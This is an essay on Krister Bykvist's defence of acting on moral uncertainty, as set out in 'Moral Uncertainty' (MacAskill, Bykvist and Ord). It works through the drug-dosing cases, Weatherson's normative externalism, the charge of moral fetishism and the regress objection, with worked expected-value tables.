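# Krister Bykvist's defence of taking moral uncertainty seriously

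## The doctor's case for acting on moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable that would remain even if a person knew all the relevant non-moral facts. Suppose Alice has £20. She knows it would buy four bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may still not know whether she has to buy the nets or may spend the money on a restaurant meal, because she is unsure how much she owes distant strangers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) open *Moral Uncertainty* with this example and ask how someone in Alice's position should act when she has to decide while still in doubt.

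Krister Bykvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, defends uncertaintism, the view that what a person ought to do, in an important sense of "ought", depends partly on her credences in moral claims (her degrees of confidence in them, from 0 to 1). On the opposing view, Alice should do whatever morality in fact requires, regardless of her doubts. *Moral uncertainty* (Bykvist 2017), a survey article in Philosophy Compass, discusses the main problems the subject raises and some proposed solutions. The first chapter of the 2020 book defends uncertaintism more fully.

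The book's arguments belong to all three authors, but its acknowledgements give some idea of Bykvist's share. Section III of the first chapter, which answers the critics, draws "to some extent" on two of his papers, *How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It* (2011) and a paper on environmental ethics that the book dates to 2014. Sections I and II, where the medical cases appear, draw in part on William MacAskill's doctoral thesis, though the footnotes to those cases refer to the same two papers.

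### From Jackson's doctor to Susan

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the original case in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes it. Jill, a physician, has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

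In one sense Jill ought to prescribe the drug that would cure John completely. But she doesn't know which drug that is, and guessing would carry an even chance of killing him. So there seems to be another sense in which she ought to prescribe the safe drug, which would partially cure him. The encyclopedia illustrates this with values of 100 for a perfect cure, 90 for a partial one and −100 for death. Weighted by probability, these give each risky drug an expected value of 0, against 90 for the safe one. Jill knows the safe drug is not the best of the three, so a rule of doing whatever is most likely to be best would exclude the only sensible choice.

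MacAskill and colleagues retell Jill's story with a doctor called Susan, and then, in "Susan and the Medicine—II", change the doubt from one about chemistry to one about morality. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would save her but leave her disabled, at half the welfare of a healthy life. Giving it all to Charlotte would cure her completely. If Susan divides it, both survive, each at slightly less than half of full welfare. She is certain that welfare should be combined by adding it up. But she is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or exactly as much as a human's, and she has no time to think further.

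| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if chimpanzees count for nothing | Value if chimpanzees count fully | Expected value at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The welfare figures come from the book. The last column is not calculated in this chapter, but it follows from those figures by the method the authors go on to defend. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of those values, each weighted by the agent's credence in the theory. With even credences, splitting the drug easily has the highest expected choiceworthiness. On these figures, it remains the best option as long as Susan's credence that chimpanzees count fully is between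 about 2 and 96 per cent.

The sum assumes that the two views share a scale, so that a unit of Anne's welfare is worth the same on both. Justifying such an assumption is in general a serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Brian Hedden among those who think that nobody can solve it, since there may be no fact about how a violated right on one theory compares with a lost life on another. Susan's case is about as easy as such cases get, because she doubts only whether Charlotte's welfare counts and is sure that Anne's does. The scale also doesn't have to be exact, since splitting still comes out ahead if we multiply or divide every value on the view that chimpanzees count fully by ten.

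Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, describes a case with the same structure that is closer to ordinary medicine. A patient asks a doctor to amputate a healthy leg that feels alien to him. If autonomy matters more than avoiding harm, amputating is very good, and keeping him under surveillance to stop him from attempting it himself is very bad. If avoiding harm matters more, the reverse is true. Referring him for therapy would help a little, without the risk of doing something very bad.

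In Susan's case, MacAskill and colleagues add that chimpanzees do in fact count fully, so the right act is to give Charlotte everything. They still think this would be morally reckless of Susan, just as it would be reckless of the other doctor to gamble on the perfect cure. In a footnote, they suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has reflected at length on humans and chimpanzees and explains what she came to believe and why. They stipulate that Susan will forget the whole episode afterwards, so the knowledge does no further good. Surely she should buy the letter. Yet whichever view is true, buying it and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than doing the right thing straight away and keeping the $5. Anyone who holds that Susan ought simply to do what is in fact right must therefore accept the awkward conclusion that she ought not to buy it.

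### Two senses of "ought"

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both of the views Susan takes seriously, because each view ranks another option higher. If "ought" had a single meaning, Susan's conclusion that she ought to split the drug would contradict both views, and she would have to revise her confidence in them. But she has no reason to do that, since she learns nothing about the moral importance of chimpanzees by deciding to split the drug. MacAskill and colleagues infer that the "ought" in her conclusion differs from the "ought" of first-order moral theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantianism, which rank acts without regard to the agent's moral doubts.

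This argument shows only that if there is an "ought" that favours splitting, it must be a separate one. It gives someone who never felt that Susan should split the drug no reason to believe in such an "ought". The philosopher Michael Zimmerman avoids the need for a separate "ought" because, as Field reports, he holds that the safe option in cases of this kind is the morally right one. Bykvist's *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* (dated 2013 in some catalogues) discusses the related claim that consequentialists must radically revise their theory to make room for evidence about values. On Field's summary, Bykvist leaves the first-order theory as it is. The best act remains the right act, and the safe act is what it would be rational for a morally conscientious person to do.

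The separation matters most in answering Brian Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014). Weatherson defends normative externalism, the view that the most important norms do not depend on what an agent believes about them. As part of his case, he argues that a natural principle of moral caution, which he calls ProbWrong, makes moral doubt incoherent. Under ProbWrong, if one of two options might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first.

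Suppose someone is certain that ProbWrong is true, almost certain that eating meat is permissible, and certain that eating vegetables is. She also knows that she holds these opinions. From ProbWrong and her own state of mind, she can deduce that it is wrong for her to eat meat, so she should be certain that it is wrong. But she began almost certain that it was permissible. To be coherent, she must be certain either that eating meat is permissible or that it isn't. Weatherson finds this absurd, since these are hard questions and a reasonable person can be unsure about them.

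He is right about ProbWrong. Its problem is that it uses "wrong" in the same sense in both halves of the principle, which turns a doubt about wrongness into a certainty about wrongness. Using two senses avoids this. The diner can conclude that eating meat would be inappropriate given her doubts and still think it almost certainly permissible.

Weatherson anticipates this way out. He says his objection works against any version of the principle with the same word in both places, and he notes that Ted Lockhart, who wrote an earlier book on the subject, defends something like a version on which choosing what might be wrong is *irrational*. Weatherson declines to refute such variants one at a time, which he compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole. He suggests instead that the intuition behind them is really an intuition in favour of ProbWrong, and so deserves suspicion. Susan's case is good evidence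 against that suggestion. ProbWrong applies only where some option is definitely permissible, and Susan has no such option. The option that seems sensible in her case is the one she *knows* to be wrong, so that intuition doesn't come from ProbWrong.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two readings of the second "ought". On the first, it could be a moral "ought" at a higher level. First-order theories specify what Susan morally ought to do, and when she can't tell which of them is right, there is a further moral question about what to do given that uncertainty. To support this reading, they point out that people are open to moral criticism if they know all the facts and do what they think is very likely wrong when another option carries no such risk.

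The "ought" could also be one of rationality, concerned with what a person should do or intend given her beliefs and preferences. A doctor who cared nothing for right and wrong might rationally do anything with the vial, so the argument is restricted to morally conscientious agents. Such an agent tries her best to find out what is right and wrong. She prefers doing right to doing wrong, is indifferent between acts that are equally right (leaving aside acts beyond the call of duty), and cares more about serious wrongs than about minor ones. If Susan is conscientious in this sense, her wish to avoid an even chance of an extreme wrong is much stronger than her wish to avoid a slight wrong. It then follows from ordinary decision theory that it is rational for her to split the drug.

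This second reading has an obvious gap, because it may be perfectly rational for people who don't care whether they do wrong to run the risk. The authors reply that such people still do something a conscientious and rational person with the same credences would not do, and in that respect they act less than virtuously. Similarly, a selfish shopkeeper who always gives correct change because it is good for business acts as an honest person would, whatever his motives. The standard can therefore apply to agents who lack the preferences it refers to, although the account now includes an element of virtue ethics.

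The authors do not insist on either reading. They use "appropriate" as a neutral word for whatever status an option has when it is the one to choose under moral uncertainty. Bykvist is just as neutral in *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a later guest essay he wrote alone for an online textbook. He distinguishes a subjective moral "ought", which takes account of the agent's beliefs about what she objectively ought to do, from a purely rational "ought" with no further moral question behind it. He does not choose between them because he thinks the choice makes no difference to his argument.

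The choice between the moral and rational readings seems to make no difference to working out which option to take. But it may matter to the dispute with Weatherson, who complains that it sounds wrong to call a meat-eater with doubts irrational but in no way immoral. That complaint arises only on the rational reading, where Bykvist has to use the remarks about virtue to answer it.

### Weatherson's art lovers

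The case relies on a parallel between doubt about facts and doubt about values. Rosenqvist (2024) illustrates the parallel in the review *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*. An act with a 0.1 per cent risk of killing a creature that has moral standing seems just as problematic as an act that certainly kills a creature with a 0.1 per cent chance of having moral standing. So people who would never put down poison that had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a child should hesitate before poisoning rats.

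Weatherson rejects the parallel, both in his earlier paper and in *Normative Externalism* (2019). According to a review of the book, he grants that his view treats the two kinds of doubt differently but argues that this is no problem. In the earlier paper, he argues that if there were an "ought" of moral uncertainty, there would also be one for people unsure what is good for themselves, and he thinks there is no "ought" of this second kind.

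Weatherson first imagines Ricky, who is baking a cake for himself and reaches for an unmarked bottle. It almost certainly contains sweetener, but there is a small chance that it contains arsenic. Using it would plainly be irrational. Weatherson then imagines Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful but doesn't move him. A colleague has argued to him that a person's welfare consists of love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob thinks this is probably wrong, though he isn't certain, and in the story it is wrong, because welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. Stopping would be almost no trouble, but Bob walks home, and Weatherson thinks he is perfectly rational. He says it is irrational to risk, for no gain, the things that in fact make up your welfare, but it does not follow that it is irrational to risk anything that *might* turn out to be part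 of it.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that the moral and prudential cases succeed or fail together, but they deny that Bob's case supports Weatherson's conclusion. They say it is hard to imagine that Bob gives up nothing by visiting, because he could spend the time on something he enjoys, and this hidden sacrifice may explain why staying away seems reasonable. They therefore change the example so that Bob has two routes home, equally long and equally tiring, and one passes great architecture that he hasn't seen and that won't move him. They think it *is* appropriate for him to take the route past the buildings.

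This repair is sound, but it rests on a weak intuition, since many people will feel that Bob may take whichever road he likes. Weatherson's account of the difference between Bob and Ricky has a more serious problem. He says there is no chance that the gallery will increase Bob's welfare, given what welfare actually is. One could equally say there is no chance that the bottle will poison Ricky, given that it actually contains sweetener. Weatherson holds the truth about welfare fixed but lets the truth about the bottle vary, and he has to justify that difference in treatment.

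The book's other prudential examples have more at stake. Charlie firmly believes that only pleasure makes a life go well, but he gives significant credence to the view that achievement and friendship matter in themselves. He can plug into a machine that will give him much the same experiences he would have had anyway, but slightly more pleasant and all fictional. Even if he is right about pleasure, there seems to be a sense in which he shouldn't plug in, because he would be giving up friendship and achievement for slightly more pleasure, based on a theory he isn't sure of.

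Rebecca's case has the same structure as the doctor's. She is evenly divided between pleasure and self-realisation as the measure of a good life. She can choose a life devoted entirely to one of them, or a middle path that means giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path seems the obvious choice. The philosopher James Hudson had used these two goods as an example of values that obviously could not be compared.

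Weatherson describes a second art lover, Bruce, whom the book does not discuss. Bruce *would* enjoy the gallery, but he would enjoy an evening of video games with his friends more, and the games would also be good for the friendships. He is almost certain that he should therefore play the games, but he sees a small chance that John Stuart Mill was right to rank "higher" pleasures, such as those of art, above "lower" ones. Bruce plays video games, and Weatherson again sees no mistake. The two-routes reply does not help here, because it works by removing a hidden drawback of going to the gallery, whereas Bruce's case explicitly includes a real one.

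The general theory handles Bruce's case better than the reply to Bob does. Bykvist's essay contains nearly the same choice, between a museum and a spa. If Mill was right, the museum is worth 10 and the spa 2. If all pleasures count alike, the museum is worth 4 and the spa 5. So the museum has the higher expected value only for someone whose credence in Mill's view is above one in nine. At 5 per cent, for example, the spa's expected value is 4.85 and the museum's is 4.3. An uncertaintist can therefore agree with Weatherson that Bruce, who is almost certain that Mill was wrong, should stay with his friends.

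For Bruce to be a counterexample, Weatherson would have to say that Bruce could ignore Mill's view just as reasonably if it were almost as likely to be true as false and the stakes were much higher. Weatherson's externalism commits him to saying this, but Bruce's case would then be much like Charlie's, and the intuition would no longer support Weatherson.

Weatherson has another reason for his verdict on Bruce, which the arithmetic does not affect. Bruce expects to have less fun at the gallery and to learn nothing new there, so he could go only out of concern for his own welfare as such, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds something perverse in a person who is moved by that instead of by happiness and friends. He thinks the same of a diner who turns down a steak only because eating it might be wrong.

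## The diner's case and the charge of moral fetishism

Martha, the diner, prefers steak to tofu. She has read the relevant biology and philosophy and has concluded that eating meat is not wrong, though she isn't completely certain. In the story, her conclusion is correct. Weatherson thinks her remaining doubt should make no difference to what she orders.

MacAskill and colleagues describe another diner, Jane, whose choice is easier. She can order foie gras or vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case nothing favours either dish. But she also takes seriously the view that it does, and on that view she should have the risotto.

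The risotto therefore *dominates* the foie gras, meaning that it is better on one view Jane takes seriously and worse on none. If Jane is morally conscientious, she prefers to have ordered the risotto if animals matter, and is indifferent if they don't, since both dishes are then equally right. Any plausible decision theory recommends the dominant option.

The argument does not depend on how likely Jane thinks it is that animals matter, or on how bad eating foie gras would be if they did. Unlike Susan's case, it also does not require a common scale for the two views. But the argument no longer works if Jane gives even slight credence to a view on which she ought to eat the foie gras, perhaps because she owes her custom to a struggling farmer. Neither dish would then dominate, and she would have to weigh the views against each other.

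Martha has to weigh her enjoyment against the moral risk from the start, because she would enjoy the steak more and the tofu dominates only with respect to right and wrong. Weatherson criticises the argument that Martha shouldn't eat the steak because it might be wrong and the tofu is definitely permissible. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, defends uncertaintism but also rejects that argument. He thinks we also need to know *how* wrong the steak might be and what reasons there are for eating it. So an uncertaintist could accept that Martha may eat the steak if the risk is small enough, but can't agree that her doubt is irrelevant.

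### What could move Martha to refuse

Weatherson argues by elimination. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she can't be refusing the steak out of concern for the cow. Nor is she failing to value something she should, because in the story eating meat really is permissible. The only motive left is to do what morality requires, whatever that turns out to be, and Weatherson thinks there is something wrong with that motive.

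Philosophers call this *de dicto* moral concern and contrast it with *de re* concern, which is caring about the things that are in fact right. Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, illustrates the difference with two people who are both obliged to give their spare money to charity. Albert, whose concern is purely de dicto, wants to meet his obligations, isn't sure whether this is one of them, and would rather keep the money. Alicia, whose concern is purely de re, doesn't think much about obligations but wants to give.

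The low opinion of Albert's motive comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith wrote that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice, and the welfare of their friends and children. He called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care only about doing what one believes to be right. Weatherson's own example is someone who dives into a river to rescue a drowning child. If she is a good person, she does it because the child needs rescuing, not because it is the right thing to do.

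Smith's remark gives Weatherson less support than it seems to. As Sepielli points out, Smith was criticising people whose *only* ultimate motive is rightness. Martha could refuse a steak because eating it might be wrong and still love her children for their own sake. Sepielli also cites a later paper in which Smith treats uncertain moral judgements as motives in their own right and as no more fetishistic than confident ones.

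Weatherson does better with an example he takes from D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans, and plan A would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Moller wants readers to feel that Frank would be very wrong to choose plan A. Weatherson replies that if the four know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, he should listen to them, but only because of an ordinary risk of harm. If instead everyone agrees on all the effects, and the four object only because plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative, Weatherson thinks Frank should give their opinion no weight.

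That seems plausible about the Kantians. But Weatherson also considers a Frank who knows why the four object and has no time to work through the issues. He says that if this Frank authorises a kind of medical experiment for convenience, when intelligent people think it impermissible, Frank shows a striking lack of character and judgement. Weatherson thinks Frank's fault is deciding by convenience instead of weighing costs and benefits. Yet if other people's moral opinions give Frank no reason for caution, it is hard to see why it matters that intelligent people think the experiment impermissible.

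### Caring about both

MacAskill and colleagues first grant, for the sake of argument, that a concern for rightness as such is a fault. People with bad preferences can still choose more or less rationally given those preferences, so there would still be something a morally uncertain fetishist rationally ought to do. The authors don't rely much on this argument, and they admit that their subject would matter less if only morally problematic people could take it seriously.

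They then imagine someone who must press one of two buttons, A or B, and knows almost nothing about these options. On one theory she takes seriously, pressing either is right. On another, pressing A is right and pressing B is wrong. She has no idea why, and no definite credence in either theory. Surely she should press A, since pressing B risks doing wrong with nothing to gain. Concern for rightness is the only decent motive available to her, because for all she knows, her choice has nothing to do with the needy or with honesty.

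This is a good counterexample to the claim that de dicto concern is always bad. It is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty in particular, because the button-presser is missing facts as well as moral knowledge, whereas Martha knows exactly what is on her plate. The authors note that the two outcomes must differ in some descriptive way, or they could not differ morally under any theory. Weatherson could therefore treat the button-presser like the dean whose committee knows something he doesn't, and say that she should avoid B because of what it might do.

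The more important reply is that Weatherson offers a false choice, because a good agent cares both about rightness and about what makes acts right. Someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, and she would be a fetishist if she valued other people's welfare merely because she believed it made acts right. But someone who cared only about welfare and promises, and not about whether her acts were right, would also be deficient, because discovering that she had acted wrongly would not change what she cares about, as it ought to.

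According to the book, a conscientious agent's two concerns favour the same act. Suppose she can either keep a promise and cause some animals severe suffering, or break it and spare them. Her credence is evenly divided between a theory on which animals don't count, so breaking the promise is a minor wrong, and one on which they do, so keeping it is a major wrong. She should then break the promise, because keeping it risks the greater wrong. Her concern for the animals will be stronger than her concern for the promise, which also favours breaking it.

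Suppose we have 80 per cent credence in a theory that favours keeping the promise and 20 per cent in one that favours breaking it, but the stakes are higher if the second theory is true. The book doesn't assign numbers to the stakes, but we can count a right act as 0 and a minor wrong as −1.

| Option | Animals don't count (80%) | Animals count (20%) | Expected value if a major wrong is −3 | Expected value if a major wrong is −10 |
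|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | Right | Major wrong | −0.6 | −2 |
| Break the promise | Minor wrong | Right | −0.8 | −0.8 |

An expected-value rule favours risking the major wrong only if that wrong counts less than 4 times as much as the minor one. At 95 per cent confidence that animals don't count, the threshold would be 19. The chapter leaves this trade-off open, since settling it would require a fuller account of rational preference and of how to compare wrongs across theories. The authors claim only that, however we settle it, a fully conscientious agent's concern for promises and animals should support the same choice as her concern for right and wrong.

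Sepielli uses a similar idea to block the elimination argument. He thinks Martha can refuse the steak out of concern for the cow. She doesn't *value* the cow's interests if valuing them requires a settled belief that they matter, but she has some credence that they do. This can move her to a corresponding degree, just as people drive to a shop that they think might be open. If asked why she refused, she would probably mention the chance of doing wrong, but that may be because "for the cow's sake" would suggest more conviction than she has.

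Weatherson has an example that seems to count against this. Annie gets some evidence, almost certainly misleading, that her brother Jack did something horrible. Her credence in his guilt rises slightly, but she values their relationship exactly as much as before. Weatherson concludes that what we value need not change every time our credences change slightly. He is probably right, but Annie's doubt is about a fact, and Weatherson agrees that factual risks should affect what we do. If the horrible thing were drunk driving, Annie could love Jack as much as ever and still have a good reason not to lend him her car. So the example doesn't show that Martha's doubt should have no effect on her order.

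Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, is more willing to accept the de dicto motive. He argues that someone who doesn't know which features of the world matter morally can only aim at moral value as such, and that this aim will lead her to consider every feature that might matter. On his view, Martha attends to the cow because she cares about morality. This describes many people with moral doubts more naturally, but he still has to show that the motive is respectable.

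### Huckleberry Finn

One might still wonder whether an agent whose concerns follow her moral beliefs so closely is conscientious in the right way, since those beliefs may be terrible. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape slavery out of compassion, although he is convinced that this is wrong. In an earlier review, Weatherson used Huck to argue that a person can be morally conscientious despite badly mistaken moral beliefs.

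MacAskill and colleagues respond by distinguishing two ways to assess a person. We can assess her internally, by how well her preferences fit her own moral beliefs and credences, or externally, by whether those beliefs are true and whether she cares about what in fact matters. Huck does badly internally. Externally his record is mixed, because he falsely believes he is doing wrong but cares about what in fact matters. MacAskill and colleagues see no need to choose between the two assessments. They draw a comparison with someone deceived by an evil demon, who may organise her beliefs impeccably and still know almost nothing.

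Weatherson himself allows some internal criticism. He calls someone a hypocrite if they are almost sure that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway, when in fact it isn't wrong. He admits that Huck is a hypocrite in the same sense, but Huck goes against his beliefs for the sake of Jim's freedom, whereas the meat-eater does so for a tastier lunch. Giving up on morality for something so trivial and selfish reveals a bad character.

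Weatherson says Martha escapes this criticism because having *some* credence that an act is worse is different from believing that it is. But this reply relies heavily on that difference. Suppose a diner is 45 per cent confident that eating her lunch is gravely wrong, and eats it because it tastes slightly better. She doesn't believe that she is doing wrong, but her character still looks much like the hypocrite's.

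### Can the concern be outweighed?

Weatherson considers the suggestion that rightness might be one of several concerns we have. If so, he says, our other concerns may outweigh it, and the argument that Martha must refuse the steak fails.

It does fail, but uncertaintists needn't defend it. They hold that moral credences *help* settle what a person ought to do, and a consideration can do that without always being decisive. Jane is the better test because she has no competing reason, so even a faint concern for doing right is enough to tip her towards the risotto. Weatherson would have to say she shouldn't have even that faint concern.

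Weatherson does believe this, although he describes his replies to the remaining objections as the least developed in his paper. People sometimes make great sacrifices because, they say, it is the right thing to do, and we admire them for it. Weatherson has to say that they are really acting on some other value, such as freedom or justice, possibly one they can't articulate. He concedes that this is "not optimal". He also has to explain why it is good to reflect on moral questions, and suggests that we do it to systematise and reconcile our values, not out of concern for rightness as such. Sepielli objects that we seem to need to think more about hard moral questions precisely because we are uncertain about them, just as scientists need to do more research on an unsettled medical question even if their current view happens to be correct.

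### Cowardice and machismo

Weatherson makes a larger concession about thick moral properties, such as cowardice, honesty and free-riding, which are descriptively rich, whereas rightness and wrongness are thin. He agrees that avoiding an act because it *might* be cowardly is not fetishistic. Eating meat while leaving the killing to someone else, for instance, might be cowardly. But he thinks this is a weak reason to avoid eating meat, because the cowardice would be a fairly minor vice and the act probably isn't cowardly anyway.

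MacAskill and colleagues think Weatherson has thereby conceded a lot. They describe an agent who is unsure which of two theories of virtue is correct. Both count compassion as a virtue, but one counts machismo as a virtue and the other as a vice. She can do something compassionate or something macho. The compassionate act is right on both theories and the macho act may express a vice, so she should choose the compassionate one. They say Weatherson seems willing to agree.

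This probably reads too much into the concession. The meat-eater who worries about cowardice assumes that cowardice is bad and wonders whether her act is cowardly, whereas the agent in the book's example knows that her act would be macho and wonders whether machismo is bad. She is in the same position as Frank when the Kantians on his committee object. He knows that plan A violates the categorical imperative and doubts only whether that matters, and Weatherson said that this sort of doubt should not influence him. In the book's favour, Weatherson does accept the phrase "virtue uncertainty" for what he is conceding. But he explains the concession by insisting that wrongness can't be an extra motive on top of the thick property, and being a vice seems to be an extra motive of the same kind.

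The book only briefly mentions a better example, in which someone is sure that kindness and honesty both matter but unsure which matters more. Sepielli gives a similar case of a medical board that has to weigh a patient's autonomy against the patient's well-being. The board members already care about both, so they don't need to care about rightness as such. Weatherson could still say that they ought to follow whichever weighting is correct, but he could not call them fetishists for taking their doubt into account.

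Sepielli also thinks that Weatherson moves too quickly from thick properties to vices. Martha might want to avoid something tantamount to murder, which is much harder to outweigh than slight cowardice. Weatherson could object that the concept of murder includes wrongness. Sepielli replies that the concepts of most virtues and vices likewise include reasons, and Weatherson already allows us to be motivated by those.

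### From a bad motive to a false norm

Even if Weatherson is right that Martha could refuse the steak only from a bad motive, she could still have a reason to refuse it. A vain man who would give to famine relief only to impress his neighbours still ought to give. Sepielli makes this objection, which seems the most damaging. The quality of a motive may affect how much credit someone deserves, but it is strange to weigh it alongside pleasure or autonomy when deciding what to do.

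He also asks what Martha is supposed to do instead. Once she is aware of her doubt, she can follow some rule for handling it or take what he calls a leap of faith. Someone who leaps seems reckless by her own standards, so it isn't clear that her motives are any better.

Hicks takes the charge of fetishism to be about moral worth, the credit a person earns by acting for the right reasons. On this reading, the charge is that someone who plays safe either ignores the reasons that bear on her choice or responds to a mere label. Hicks answers that moral doubt is an obstacle to acting well, and that obstacles give us reasons of their own. If a corrupt representative is blocking just laws, we have a reason to vote him out or, if we can't, to find another way to get the laws passed. Similarly, doubt gives Martha a reason to think harder and, if she can't resolve it, sometimes a reason to play safe.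 If she plays safe for that reason, she is responding to a real moral reason.

Weatherson would presumably deny that doubt creates any such reason, and Hicks acknowledges not having fully defended the idea. Two further examples are more persuasive. Fatima is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism and says that she just wants to do the right thing. Anthony says the same while deciding whether to set his cat on fire for fun. Fatima's remark is ordinary, but Anthony's is horrifying because his idea of rightness has no content, so *anything* might turn out to be right. Fatima and Martha already know a good deal about what right and wrong acts look like.

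### People who don't care

The replies so far concern people who care at least somewhat about morality. Michael Zimmerman objects that an account based on an agent's preferences provides no guidance for anyone who lacks the relevant preferences. MacAskill and colleagues can say that what is rational for a half-hearted person depends on how much she cares about morality compared with everything else, but this reply doesn't help with someone who doesn't care at all.

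Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks this problem goes deeper. Conscientiousness comes in degrees, and it isn't irrational to care about dinner as well as morality. He argues that the book's theory either requires people to care only about morality or wrongly assumes that they do. He would replace the values each moral theory gives the options with how strongly the agent desires each option on the supposition that the theory is true. Suppose Martha would want the steak by a margin of 5 if eating it were fine, and the tofu by a margin of 30 if eating steak were gravely wrong. Then she should order the steak if her credence that it is wrong is 10 per cent, and the tofu if it is 20 per cent. A diner who would want the steak just as much either way should order it whatever her credence.

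Makins accepts that verdict, because he is describing only how to pursue one's ends, and he allows that such a diner may still deserve moral criticism. The book's proposed criticism is that a person who doesn't care about the risk lacks a motive that a conscientious person with the same credences would have, and that having this motive is one of the moral ideals. On this view, her act also falls short of the kind of standard that the self-interested shopkeeper meets by giving correct change.

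The indifferent diner may be unimpressed, but she would be equally unimpressed to hear that eating meat is wrong, and few people would conclude that she may therefore do as she likes. A footnote in the book mentions a more radical alternative, which it credits to Tarsney and doesn't pursue. On his approach, rationality requires a person's intentions to cohere with her moral beliefs and credences, whatever she wants. A diner who thinks her meal may well be a serious wrong would then be irrational to ignore the risk, even if she doesn't care about it at all.

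## The agent unsure which rule to follow and the regress objection

Susan splits the drug because that option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. But she might doubt that she should maximize expected choiceworthiness. Perhaps she should instead act on the moral theory she finds most plausible, or choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. If her doubts about morality affect what she ought to do, it seems that her doubts about which rule to follow should affect it too. She would then need another rule for choosing among these rules, and she could doubt that one as well.

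MacAskill and colleagues sort these doubts into levels. At level 1, someone is unsure about first-order morality. At level 2, she is unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, at level 3 she is unsure how to deal with her level 2 uncertainty, and so on without end. If she has to deal with all these doubts before she acts, she will never act.

### Weatherson's four options

Weatherson raises the regress to answer a complaint about his own view. The complaint is that "do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be" is useless to a person in doubt, who needs a standard she can live by. He replies, drawing on Elizabeth Harman's work, that his opponents can't supply such a standard either, because they disagree among themselves about how to handle moral doubt.

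He imagines an agent with four options. Option A is the right one, but she is convinced it is horrible, which leaves B, C and D. She divides her credence among three moral theories, X, Y and Z. A score of 0 means an option is permissible according to a theory, and a negative score shows how wrong it is.

| Option | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
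|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson prints −2 as D's expected value, but his figures give −1, and D comes first either way.)

The agent turns to philosophy for help and finds two rules. The first is to do what is most probably permissible, which is B. The second, Sepielli's, is to maximise expected value, which means choosing D. Weatherson attributes the first rule to Ted Lockhart, although Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, lists Lockhart among those who reject it. Each rule ranks last the option that the other selects. Deciding between them is as hard as settling the philosophers' dispute, so she adopts a further rule, which is never to do what any plausible theory of moral doubt ranks last. That excludes B and D, and she chooses C.

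C is a much worse compromise than the one Susan makes. Splitting the drug is nearly as good as the best option on both of Susan's views, whereas C is halfway between B and D in its chance of being permissible but barely better than B in expected value. Suppose the agent instead gives each rule's top-ranked option 1 point and its bottom-ranked option 0, scores C in proportion, and weights the two rules equally. B and D then score 0.5 each, and C scores about 0.32. C can't come first on this method, however she divides her confidence between the rules. So there are at least two ways of handling her second doubt, and they give different results. She would have to go up another level to choose between them.

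Weatherson concludes that anyone who theorises about these matters will eventually impose a standard that some people sincerely reject, and so every theorist "has to be a little bit externalist".

### Where the doubts might stop

MacAskill and colleagues first reply that the regress argument commits a scope fallacy. Any runner in a race could be the sole winner, but it doesn't follow that they all could be. Similarly, even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once.

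They also doubt that she could be uncertain at every level, since human minds are limited. Even working out what uncertainty at level 4 would be is tricky, and they think no human being could have infinitely many such uncertainties in a single situation.

Both replies are less reassuring if a person can doubt many levels with a single thought, such as the belief that no substantial claim about how to make decisions is ever quite certain. Tarsney says in his dissertation that a philosophically astute agent will realise something close to this. And even if she can't think past level 4, that explains why she stops there but doesn't show that it is a good place to stop.

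The authors then sketch a way of dealing with higher levels of uncertainty. An agent who is not uncertain about first-order morality should follow it. An agent who is uncertain about it, but not about how to handle that uncertainty, should follow the theory at the second level. If the agent is uncertain about that as well, they should go up to the third level, and so on until they reach a level about which they are not uncertain. This gives an answer to every agent whose uncertainty ends at some level.

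Weatherson's agent is uncertain about X, Y and Z, and about the two rules for choosing among them. She has no doubts about her rule of avoiding whatever either of those two rules ranks last, so on the natural reading of the ladder she should choose C. But the book defends maximising expected choiceworthiness when moral theories are comparable, as they are here, and that favours D.

This isn't strictly a contradiction. Susan's case already required one "ought" for what is in fact right and another for what is appropriate given her moral doubts, and the regress adds a third for doubts about what is appropriate. The agent ought to choose A in the first sense, D in the second and C in the third. But the argument for the second "ought" relied on the feeling that Susan would be reckless not to split the drug, and hardly anyone will feel that the agent would be reckless not to choose C.

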